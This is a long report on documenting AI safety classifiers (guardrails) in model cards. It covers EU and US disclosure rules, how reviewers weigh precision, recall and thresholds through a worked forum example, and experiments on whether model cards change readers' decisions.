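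As written, this requires more than most guardrail developers publish. A platform that buys a classifier has to report its recall even if the developer never measured it. But the template has no columns for the tool's developer, version or threshold, or for the number of test items, so another company considering the same classifier might not be able to tell which row describes it.

The duty also concerns content that users provide. A guardrail that screens a chatbot's own answers therefore probably falls outside it.

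### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the Act leaves "accuracy" vague and doesn't specify which data to test on or who decides the correct answers. The literal measure also works badly when violations are rare. In the earlier live-service example, the tool would be 99.0% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, so a platform could improve its reported accuracy by switching its moderation off.

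The template, which came a year later, partly fixes this by adding precision and recall. But companies still choose their own sample, and the instructions describe all three figures as "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that makes recall useless, because the content a tool removed doesn't include the violations it missed.

The invented example from the start of this report shows how much the choice matters. A tool screened 1,000 comments, 100 of which were violations. It flagged 125 comments, 80 of them correctly. Suppose the platform removed everything flagged, and users won appeals over nine of the 45 wrongful removals.

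| How the platform measures errors | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label all 1,000 comments | 93.5% | 64% | 80% |
| People label only the 125 removed comments | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| A removal counts as wrong only if the user wins an appeal | 92.8% | 92.8% | 100% |

Three platforms could publish these three rows about the same tool, and each could defend its method. A careful reader might find the difference in method in the free-text field, but software that compares only the numbers would not detect it. The Commission gives the volume of moderation decisions in areas such as scams as an example of what the template makes easy to compare, but that is much simpler to count.

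Outsiders can use appeals data to look for some moderation errors. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* does this for a spike in Meta's enforcement actions. If Meta had begun removing more posts that broke no rules, more users would probably have appealed, but the number of appeals stayed level. The next step is to check how many appeals succeeded. This method can find false alarms that users notice and contest. It can also find content that the platform wrongly left up, but only if someone reported it and then complained about the decision.

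Even this check requires figures that can be linked to each other. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that DSA reports often give moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate totals, so a reader can't work out what share of automatic deletions the platform later reversed.

Article 37 of the DSA also requires the largest platforms, but not smaller services, to pay for independent audits. Zornetta (2026) calls these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because platforms' reports have long been impossible to verify and critics have seen the reports as public relations. An auditor could ask for the labelled sample behind a recall figure, which no outside reader can do.

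### Instructions for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a full model card, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must supply instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lists what the instructions must contain:

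- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, with the metrics used, and the system's robustness and cybersecurity
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that performance
- uses, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
- measures for human oversight, hardware needs and maintenance

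An entry like the one on Llama Guard 3 and long inputs would fit the third item well. The second item is weaker than it looks because the provider picks the metric. If the provider reports only an F1 score, a buyer can't work out how many false alarms to expect.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Systems on the market before the relevant start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

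### When a guardrail is a safety component

Under the amended AI Act, a component is a "safety component" if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Many guardrails seem to meet this definition, but a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the product falls under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. An ordinary chatbot or discussion forum meets neither condition.

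If the clinics' chat assistant from the earlier example were legally a medical device that needed such an assessment, a guardrail meant to detect patients in danger would probably be a safety component. If the clinics used the assistant only to book appointments, and it was not a medical device, no such duty would apply to the guardrail.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) clarify the details, though the Commission issued them for consultation in May, before the amendment became law. Under the guidelines, false negatives and false positives both count as failures, and serious psychological trauma counts as harm to health. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and damage to a company's reputation doesn't count, so a filter that only stops the assistant from swearing would fall outside the definition. The fault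 that made Perspective notorious would usually fall outside it too, because wrongly rejecting a gay user's comment rarely endangers anyone's health or property.

Annex III includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, so a guardrail that stops an AI agent from shutting down a substation might be high-risk. A detector of planted instructions might not be, because the Act excludes critical infrastructure components used solely for cybersecurity. That exclusion doesn't extend to regulated products, where such a detector could still count as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

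What a developer writes in a model card can affect whether a tool meets the definition, because the Commission's draft bases a tool's purpose on its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. But a developer can't avoid meeting the definition just by leaving safety out of the card, since a component whose failure would endanger people meets it whatever its stated purpose.

A list of uses to avoid has a more direct effect, because one sentence on a card could release a developer from telling some customers about the tool's weaknesses. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over technical documentation and explain known limitations and failure modes. This duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should make that change.

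Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information they will share. The 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a medical chatbot with a downloaded open-source classifier must still document the finished system, but has no legal right to the classifier's test results.

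### What makers of general-purpose models must provide

Since August 2025, the AI Act has separately required makers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to prepare two sets of documents (Article 53, reproduced by Better Regulation). The first describes training, testing and evaluation results, and makers give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The second goes to companies that build the model into their own systems. It starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, and interaction with other hardware and software (*Annex XII*, as published by ai-act-law.eu).

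Annex XII doesn't list evaluation results. A regulator can therefore obtain test scores that an integrator has no explicit right to see, even though the integrator has to set a threshold.

This duty applies when a company builds a guardrail from a general-purpose model, as OpenAI's guardrails library does with GPT-4.1 mini. A small classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" is not a general-purpose model. It is less clear whether gpt-oss-safeguard is one, because OpenAI trained it for classification but people can also use it as a chatbot.

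Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both sets of documents unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption could be important for guardrails, because people download many of them. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most popular open models.

### Guardrails as a legal defence

One part of the AI Act gives companies a reason to document guardrails, though it doesn't require a model card. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic, non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

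The regulation's preamble names prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the possible safeguards. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider relying on a classifier would need evidence of the classifier's recall on the prohibited material and of how well it works when users try to get around it. The provider would also need to show what it did after people reported misuse. If the classifier's developer has published none of this, the provider has to produce it itself.

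Testing may involve trying to generate illegal images. The preamble allows for this in red-teaming and evaluation only where national law provides a defence. If the generator is built into a very large platform, the Commission first looks at the platform's risk assessments and audits under the DSA.

### The United States

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, told those buying large language models to request model, system or data cards from vendors. The request covers a guardrail only if the guardrail is part of what the agency buys, and it doesn't require the vendor to report recall or false positive rates.

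State law on frontier AI is aimed at much larger models than most guardrails. As Chae and colleagues note, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A guardrail built on a model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 1/140 of the threshold. Its developer may still describe it in a report on a larger model it protects, but the law doesn't require separate error rates for the guardrail.

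### Which card entries the law requires

| Rule | Who writes | For whom | Error figures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA reports | Online services, except most small ones | The public | Accuracy, precision and recall for each type of system | Regulators, plus independent auditors for the largest platforms |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers | Deployers | Accuracy, by a metric the provider chooses | The provider or an outside assessor before sale, then market authorities |
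| AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers, with an open-source exemption | Integrators, and authorities on request | Evaluation results for authorities only | The AI Office |
| AI Act, ban on abusive images | Providers who rely on safeguards | Authorities, if they investigate | None specified, but the safeguards must demonstrably work | The AI Office or national authorities |
| US federal purchasing | Vendors of language models | The agency buying the model | None specified for guardrails | The agency |
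| California's frontier law | Developers of the largest models | Mainly the public | None specified for guardrails | State authorities |

As of December 2026, platforms covered by the DSA are the only companies in this table that must publish precision and recall for a safety classifier, and only the largest must break the figures down by language. These platforms and makers of general-purpose models must also document what their tools are for. A duty to describe the known weaknesses of high-risk systems will take effect later, and those descriptions will go to deployers, not necessarily to the public.

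None of these rules expressly requires anyone to report calibration error, confidence intervals, recall at several false positive rates, or a statement on contamination. The DSA instructions list the false positive rate only as an example of what a platform may add. A buyer who needs these figures from a classifier's developer will usually have to require them in the contract.

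## How do reviewers use a card to reach a decision?

Before asking a developer for missing figures, a reviewer has to know which ones the decision depends on. Researchers have studied what people look for in model cards, but little of that work concerns guardrails.

### What readers look for

*User Studies* (2022), from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked eight people what they wanted to know about a model. They included two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, but nobody whose job title mentioned moderation, purchasing or auditing. Three wanted to know what task the model performs. Others asked about training, code for running the model, its limitations and its licence. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second in their reading order for a card, and they found it among the hardest to write.

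Hugging Face's *Appendix* lists their complaints, which included empty cards, overly technical cards and layouts that differed between developers. Most also found a highly interactive card overwhelming, and several suggested offering it to advanced readers as an addition to a basic card. A developer who fills in a whole coverage grid should probably put a short summary above it.

A much larger study had a similar result. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected 11,278 discussions containing questions from Hugging Face's model pages. In a random sample with 419 questions, they found that 178 (42.5%) had a place in Mitchell and colleagues' template.

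| Section of the template | Questions |
|---|---|
| Model details | 88 |
| Intended use | 38 |
| Training data | 27 |
| Quantitative analyses | 13 |
| Evaluation data | 8 |
| Metrics | 4 |

Only 25 of the 419 questions (6%) were about the model's test results or how the developer tested it. Reviewers may still need test results, because people who post on a model's page have often already chosen the model and are trying to make it run, while a buyer who rejects a tool for lack of evidence has little reason to post.

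Of the questions the template didn't cover, 82 were about how to use the model, including how to format a prompt. Prompt format can affect a safety classifier's accuracy, since a different prompt template can change its verdicts.

Asking the developer is an unreliable substitute for a complete card. Toma and colleagues found that 43% of the discussions they studied got a reply within a day and 31% never got one. A complete card doesn't prevent every question, though, since 22 people in the sample asked something the documentation already answered.

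A public task log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project tracker used by Wikipedia's developers, shows an engineer at an early stage of reviewing a guardrail, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. The engineer's first notes from the trial cover the licence, the memory required (14.3 GiB) and the response time (about one second for a short request). Users on Hugging Face ask about the same practical matters. It makes sense to check these first, because a tool that won't run on the available hardware needs no further review.

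A review should involve both engineers and safety analysts, because judging accuracy takes technical and subject knowledge. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), a study with people who work in the field, describes a gap between the technical knowledge needed to write prompts and adapt models and the subject knowledge that safety analysts have. An engineer may not notice that a definition of harassment leaves out a common form of abuse, and an analyst may not notice that a card omits the false positive rate.

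### From requirement to judgement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a more formal, five-step process. The institute wrote it for developers of the most capable AI models, who need to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. A template turns the principles into questions for the developer to answer. A reviewer of a single classifier can follow the same steps, though a model card helps with only some of them.

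| Step | What the institute recommends | What a classifier's card can supply | What the reviewer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom | Definitions to compare with the requirement | The requirement itself |
| Safeguards plan | List measures that block harmful output, keep dangerous users out, and keep both kinds of measure working | Where the classifier can run | All the other measures |
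| Evidence | Gather results from attacks by testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks | Results on fixed test sets, and sometimes on attacks | Tests of the finished product |
| Reassessment | Plan regular new tests | Version and test date | A schedule and someone to carry it out |
| Judgement | Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Nothing | The decision and the reasons for it |

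The first step turns a rule for users, such as "users may not plan cyberattacks with the model", into a requirement for safeguards, such as "safeguards must prevent users from planning cyberattacks with the model". A tester can then try to show that the safeguards don't meet the requirement. The institute also encourages developers to have outsiders gather or check the evidence, and to publish the final justification with sensitive details removed.

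The last step is difficult because a test score doesn't measure how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers one way to get from test results to an estimate of that risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can test. In the example, a hypothetical developer hires testers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer then uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers the extra effort would discourage, and compares the resulting risk with a limit set in advance.

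Recall on a fixed test set can't replace the effort estimate. If a classifier catches 90% of attacks, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Banning accounts after the second caught attempt would greatly reduce that chance, but the classifier's card can't include the effect of a ban that another company imposes.

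For the same reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major way a company offers its model. It also recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts and break down results by type of biological risk. The report states that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

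### Choosing between open safety models

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) includes a guide for teams with more ordinary moderation problems. The guide's first selection questions are how accurate a model is on the team's own policy and how much it costs to run.

Cost affects protection because a team may only be able to afford to run an expensive model on part of its traffic. A model with 90% recall that checks a random fifth of all posts catches 18% of violations. A cheaper one with 60% recall that checks every post catches 60%.

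ROOST published the guide with Musubi to mark the launch of Musubi's own classifier, so readers have reason to test its recommendations themselves. The advice to measure accuracy on one's own policy is still sound. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model's built-in judgement may match a benchmark's rules but not a customer's.

ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) announced a workshop where people could try this. Participants brought one section of their rules and three to five examples, and the organisers planned to run them through several models. A test this small can expose a badly worded rule, but it can't establish an error rate, because a model that gets all five examples right could still be wrong 45% of the time.

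### A worked decision

Suppose a home-repair forum wants a classifier to find harassment. The forum receives 200,000 posts a day, 180,000 in English and 20,000 in Portuguese. After dealing with user reports, its six moderators can each review 400 flagged posts a day, or 2,400 in total.

The forum first needs to know how common harassment is. Moderators read 4,000 random English posts and find 20 violations, a prevalence of 0.5%. That implies about 900 harassing English posts a day (95% interval roughly 600 to 1,400). The forum assumes the same prevalence in Portuguese, which adds another 100.

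It then writes down a requirement that moderators see at least half of all harassing posts within a day and that the tool raise no more flags than they can review.

**Intended use.** The card describes a tool that helps moderators decide what to read first, and it lists automatic removal as a use to avoid. The forum had planned to hide every flagged post immediately, but decides to leave them visible until a moderator has read them. The card's definition of harassment covers insults and threats but not publishing someone's home address, which the forum also forbids. The forum will rely on user reports to catch those posts.

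If the card didn't state an intended use, the forum should still start with human review, because a moderator can correct a false alarm before it affects anyone. If the card gave no definitions, moderators would have to run borderline posts through the tool to find out what it flags.

**Coverage.** The developer reports a separate result for harassment in English but includes Portuguese only in an average across eight languages, so the forum treats Portuguese as untested. If the card gave no results by language, the forum would treat English as untested too, and its own test would be the only evidence it had.

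The card gives recall and the false positive rate at three thresholds. The forum applies these rates to its 900 harassing and 179,100 harmless English posts to estimate how many flags to expect at each threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.5% | 540 | 896 | 1,436 |
| 0.70 | 72% | 1% | 648 | 1,791 | 2,439 |
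| 0.55 | 81% | 2% | 729 | 3,582 | 4,311 |

The middle setting would already give moderators slightly more than they can read, before adding any Portuguese posts. The forum therefore starts with 0.80.

It couldn't have made this table from an F1 score alone. It could instead run the tool on a day's posts without acting on the verdicts and count the flags. The count would show the moderators' workload without any labelling, but not the share of flags that are correct.

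### Testing the tool on the forum's own posts

The forum runs the classifier on the 4,000 posts that moderators have labelled. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier flags 44 of the 3,980 harmless posts, or 1.1%. The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 1.5%, so chance doesn't explain the difference from the card's 0.5%. Many of the false alarms contain phrases like "kill the power". If the card described the harmless posts in the developer's test, the forum could check whether they included similar phrases. Either way, the forum should use its own figure of 1.1% for planning.

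The 20 violations in the sample are too few to measure recall. The tool catches 11 of them, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 34% to 74%. The forum adds 300 English posts that moderators have removed for harassment, and the tool catches 186, or 62%. This is close to the card's 60%, but users had reported most of those posts, and recall could be lower on abuse that nobody reports.

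At the measured false positive rate, the tool would raise about 2,540 flags a day on English posts, which is too many. The forum raises the threshold to 0.88, where the tool flags 20 of the 3,980 harmless posts. Because the forum chose that threshold using those posts, moderators label 2,000 new posts to check it. The tool flags 12 of the 1,990 harmless posts among them, or 0.6%, with an interval of 0.3% to 1.1%. At this threshold, it catches 159 of the 300 removed posts, or 53%.

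The forum can now expect about 1,560 English flags a day, about 480 of them correct. It could have found this threshold even if the card had given none, as long as the tool returned scores. If the tool returned only "safe" or "unsafe", the forum would have to hire more moderators, leave some flags unread or choose another tool.

### A second layer for Portuguese

The forum also tries the classifier on 200 Portuguese posts that moderators have removed. The classifier catches 64, or 32%. Moderators can't find the violations it misses by reading posts at random, because even 800 Portuguese posts a day would contain only about four violations.

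ROOST notes that pairing a fast classifier with a slower reasoning model often makes sense. If the slower model checked only posts that the fast one flagged, as OpenAI's does, it wouldn't see the 68% of violations that the fast one misses, so the forum needs to send every Portuguese post directly to the slower model.

The forum considers gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI suggests for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier and don't need an immediate answer. Both conditions apply here. At one second per request, the speed recorded on Wikimedia Phabricator, checking 20,000 posts one at a time would take about five and a half hours a day. Checking all 200,000 would take 56 hours, so the forum keeps the fast classifier for English. A long policy would increase both figures.

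OpenAI has published no classification results for Portuguese, so the forum has to run another test. Suppose the model catches 140 of the 200 removed posts (70%) and flags 15 of 1,000 harmless ones (1.5%). It would raise about 370 flags a day, 70 of them correct. If it instead did as badly as the first classifier, the forum would have to record Portuguese as an open gap and rely on user reports.

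### Approval and what would reopen it

Together, the two models should raise about 1,930 flags a day and find about 550 of the 1,000 harassing posts, which narrowly meets the requirement. If recall in English is at the bottom of its interval (47%), moderators would see slightly fewer than half of all violations. If the English false positive rate is at the top of its interval, they would get about 2,730 flags a day, which is more than they can read. The forum approves the arrangement for three months and keeps its report button prominent, because the models will miss about 450 harassing posts a day.

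It records the decision so that somebody else can check it later.

| Entry | What the forum writes down |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Flagging posts for review, with no automatic removal |
| Settings | Both model versions, the English threshold of 0.88, and the exact policy and prompt templates |
| Evidence | Counts and dates from its own tests, kept apart from the developers' figures |
| Known gaps | Home addresses, and harassment that users don't report |
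| Reopen immediately if | A developer changes a model, the forum edits its harassment rule, flags exceed 2,400 on three days in a week, or Portuguese exceeds 20% of posts |
| Reopen after a monthly check if | The English classifier catches fewer than 135 of 300 newly confirmed violations |

If recall were still 53%, the classifier would have less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than 135 of the 300 violations. The violations must come from user reports or random reading. If the forum used violations that the classifier had found, the classifier would appear to catch all of them.

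To catch an unannounced update to a hosted tool, the forum can submit the same 100 posts every week and look for a sudden change in the scores.

The forum should also estimate how quickly it could respond to a problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses one month as a placeholder for the time a developer needs to notice a growing risk and reduce it. The forum can change a threshold in minutes, but replacing a classifier would take longer. Its moderators spent about 18 working days labelling 7,000 random posts, and the forum can reuse those labels to test a replacement.

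## Has anyone tested whether model cards change decisions?

An invented forum can show only how a card might help. To find out whether real reviewers decide better with one, researchers have to give some people a card, give others a different document or none, and compare what they do. Researchers have run a few such experiments on documents about models, datasets and AI products. None set out to test a safety classifier, and none checked whether people made the right choice.

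A model card could lead a reviewer to notice a problem, understand the tool better, trust it more or less, make a different choice, or make a correct one. These effects are roughly in order, but one doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a buyer can notice that a card has no results for Thai, understand what that means, and still buy the tool for a Thai website because it is the cheapest.

### Noticing a problem

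A datasheet documents a dataset, much as a model card documents a model. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 people with machine-learning experience to plan how a jewellery chain could use a set of face photographs to build software that recognises thieves. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet, which included a note that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud.

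Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time. A study would need roughly 40 people in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably.

The datasheet may have changed what people thought was relevant more than what they knew. When Boyd interviewed the participants afterwards with increasingly direct questions, everyone without a datasheet eventually named an ethical issue. A buyer might therefore get some of the same benefit from a checklist of questions, such as which languages the developer tested.

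People can also know about a problem in general but miss it in the data they are examining. One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition, then opened the photographs and judged them almost uniformly distributed.

Four participants considered looking for a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. This is the closest the experiment came to showing an effect on decisions, but Boyd recorded too few unprompted decisions to compare participants who had the datasheet with those who didn't. There was also no agreed right answer, since some participants wanted the photographs to match the chain's customers and others wanted equal numbers from every group.

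### Understanding the card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. Each analyst first explored a standard card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. A researcher then demonstrated an interactive version, which the analyst also explored. The interactive card had a plainer summary and let readers type in their own sentences, upload data and see results for particular groups of people.

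Almost half of the analysts couldn't work out from the standard card what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the name of a dataset for the name of the model. This was partly because the information came from two cards, one for a general language model and one for the version trained on this task. Many guardrails are also retrained versions of general models, so their buyers could be confused in the same way.

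Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand. But everyone saw it second, after spending time on the same model and watching a demonstration, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The analysts also liked features that need no interactivity, such as definitions, plain language and warnings. One warning appeared when a group had too few examples for a reliable result. Crisan and colleagues had seen the need for it in earlier interviews with ten experts. One expert thought the model did well on a group until noticing how small the group was.

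Neither card did much to explain safety and ethics. One analyst asked how anyone would know what counts as an unintended use. Another took "bias" to mean a technical fault in training, with no connection to discrimination. Two worried that more guidance on these subjects would give readers a false sense of security. A safety tool's card should name specific unintended uses, such as deleting comments automatically, because readers may not work them out from a general heading.

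A longer card may not help readers. *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023) tested long and short cards on non-experts. According to a summary in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), readers found the long version harder to understand, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. A developer might therefore gain trust by using a longer card, even if readers understand it less well.

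### Prompting developers to write better cards

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built a tool called DocML to get developers to write more in their model cards. It shows the card's sections beside the developer's code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the developer exports the card.

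The DocML study randomly divided 16 people who had built and shared models into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone had to choose between two models, build another, and improve a faulty card. Three people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody without it did. If DocML had no effect, random assignment would still have put all three in the DocML group 10% of the time. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until near the end of the session.

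DocML didn't help people correct mistakes. Bhat and colleagues planted three contradictions between the card and the code, which gave each group 24 chances to fix one. The group with DocML fixed nine, and the group without it fixed ten. On a safety tool's card, a wrong threshold could do more damage than a missing paragraph on ethics.

Participants in Bhat and colleagues' experiment chose between two models, but the researchers compared the documents participants wrote, not their choices. The experiment therefore addresses how to get better cards and leaves open whether better cards lead to better decisions.

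### Trusting the system

The largest experiment, with 500 participants, concerned chatbots that give health information. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed one group a generic disclaimer and four other groups a series of cards about the risks of chatbots. Two of the four groups read about general risks and two read about health risks. In each pair, one group also learned why the risks arise.

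The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average card reader trusted chatbots less than about two-thirds of the disclaimer group did. Cards about health lowered trust further. Zhou and colleagues had also hoped to make readers more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but the cards did not do this overall. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, card readers were more confident if they knew more about AI and less confident if they liked analytical thinking less.

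A reviewer who skims a model card would probably react less strongly than the participants who saw risk cards, because they had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and later write a short reflection. The disclaimer group did none of this. It is also unclear whether the loss of trust was good, because Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how well chatbots handle each kind of health question. Some participants may have become too suspicious. A buyer who became equally suspicious of every guardrail would be no better at choosing between them.

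*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people judged unlabelled AI products about the same as those labelled moderately trustworthy. If buyers treat missing model cards the same way, a developer with poor results does better by not publishing one.

### Choosing a model

In the survey by Liang and colleagues, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, or developers may put more effort into documenting popular models. To find out which, the researchers added cards to 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each.

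They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone:

effect of the card = change in downloads with a new card − change without one

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models, such as a general rise in interest. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022.

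| | Change in weekly downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 26 models | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Models left alone, same period | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| Second batch, 16 models | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

The first batch showed no effect. Downloads of the second batch rose sharply, while those of the models left alone didn't change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is a weak explanation because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the models left alone were also online over the holiday. If every model counts equally, the average rise over both batches is about 12%, nearly all of it from 16 models. The researchers call for larger, randomised studies.

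Even a reliable rise in downloads would show only that more people adopted the models. Suppose 100 teams are considering a guardrail that would suit 60 of them. The table gives invented figures for how many would download it with each kind of card.

| | Suited teams | Unsuited teams | All downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Card that reads like an advertisement | 39 | 26 | 65 |
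| Card with clear results and weaknesses | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The advertisement raises downloads by 30% and the informative card by only 10%, although the informative card leads to far better decisions. If a tool suits few of the people considering it, a good card should reduce downloads.

In a task closer to a reviewer's, Bogucka and colleagues asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full report on the system's likely impact, and others from a card that set out its benefits, risks and safeguards in plain terms. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Everyone had some documentation, so the experiment supports using a short format but doesn't test whether having documentation helps. Better emails also don't necessarily mean better decisions,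 because a well-written email can recommend the wrong system.

### How far each study reaches

| Study | Comparison | Highest rung with a result | Why it goes no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Datasheet or none | Noticed | Too few decisions, and no agreed right answer |
| Crisan and colleagues | Standard card, then interactive card | Understood | Nobody had to choose a model |
| Bracamonte and colleagues | Long or short card | Trusted | Measured readers' opinions |
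| Pfeuffer | Labelled or unlabelled products | Trusted | Measured how people perceived the products |
| Zhou and colleagues | Risk cards or a disclaimer | Trusted, with some changes in stated preference | No measure of when relying on a chatbot was right |
| Liang and colleagues | New card or none | Chose, in one batch of two | No record of whether a model suited its users |
| Bogucka and colleagues | Card or full report | Chose, in the form of a recommendation | Measured speed and the quality of the emails |

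Bhat and colleagues are missing from the table because they measured what authors wrote, not how readers responded.

Safety classifiers are better suited than most other subjects to testing whether model cards improve decisions. Once people have labelled a sample of a service's traffic, researchers can calculate how many violations a tool would miss on that service and how many false alarms it would raise. They can then compare a reviewer's decision with the best available decision.

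### The missing trial

A trial could recruit people who select or install guardrails at work and randomly give each a full card, a sparse card or no card. The full card would include results by language at several thresholds and a list of specific weaknesses. The sparse card would resemble many published ones, with an intended use, a single F1 score and a warning that the model may make mistakes.

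Everyone would read the same description of a service, including its languages, the prevalence of violations, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Without that last item, a reviewer could get a poor score just for having different priorities from the researchers. Each reviewer would then decide whether to install the tool and at what threshold. The score is the cost that a better decision would have avoided:

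avoidable cost = cost of the reviewer's decision − cost of the best available decision

Suppose an English forum and a Thai forum are offered the same tool. Each receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of which are violations. A forum loses 20 points for each miss and one point for each false alarm.

| Decision | English misses | English false alarms | English cost | Thai misses | Thai false alarms | Thai cost |
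|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 40 | 198 | 998 | 80 | 1,188 | 2,788 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 20 | 990 | 1,390 | 65 | 2,475 | 3,775 |

The right choice is to install the tool at 0.8 on the English forum and not to install it on the Thai forum. A trusting reviewer who chose 0.8 for both would have an avoidable loss of 788 points on the Thai forum, while a wary reviewer who rejected the tool for both would have an avoidable loss of 1,002 points on the English forum. A reviewer has to treat the two forums differently to get a perfect score of zero, so a card that only raised or lowered trust in the tool could not produce that score.

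The researchers would need to calculate these costs from real traffic, because a full card could make decisions worse. Llama Guard 4's recall in English, for example, was much lower in Harsh and colleagues' test than on Meta's card. A reviewer with a full card might believe the printed figure and skip the testing that a reviewer without a card might do before installing the tool. Half the people in each group should therefore get a small labelled sample to run the tool on. The results would show whether a card still helps once a reviewer has tested the tool.

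Researchers should also ask reviewers what they noticed and understood. If a reviewer with the full card installs the tool on the Thai forum, the developer needs to know whether the reviewer overlooked the Thai result or saw it and went ahead anyway, because only the first problem calls for a clearer card.

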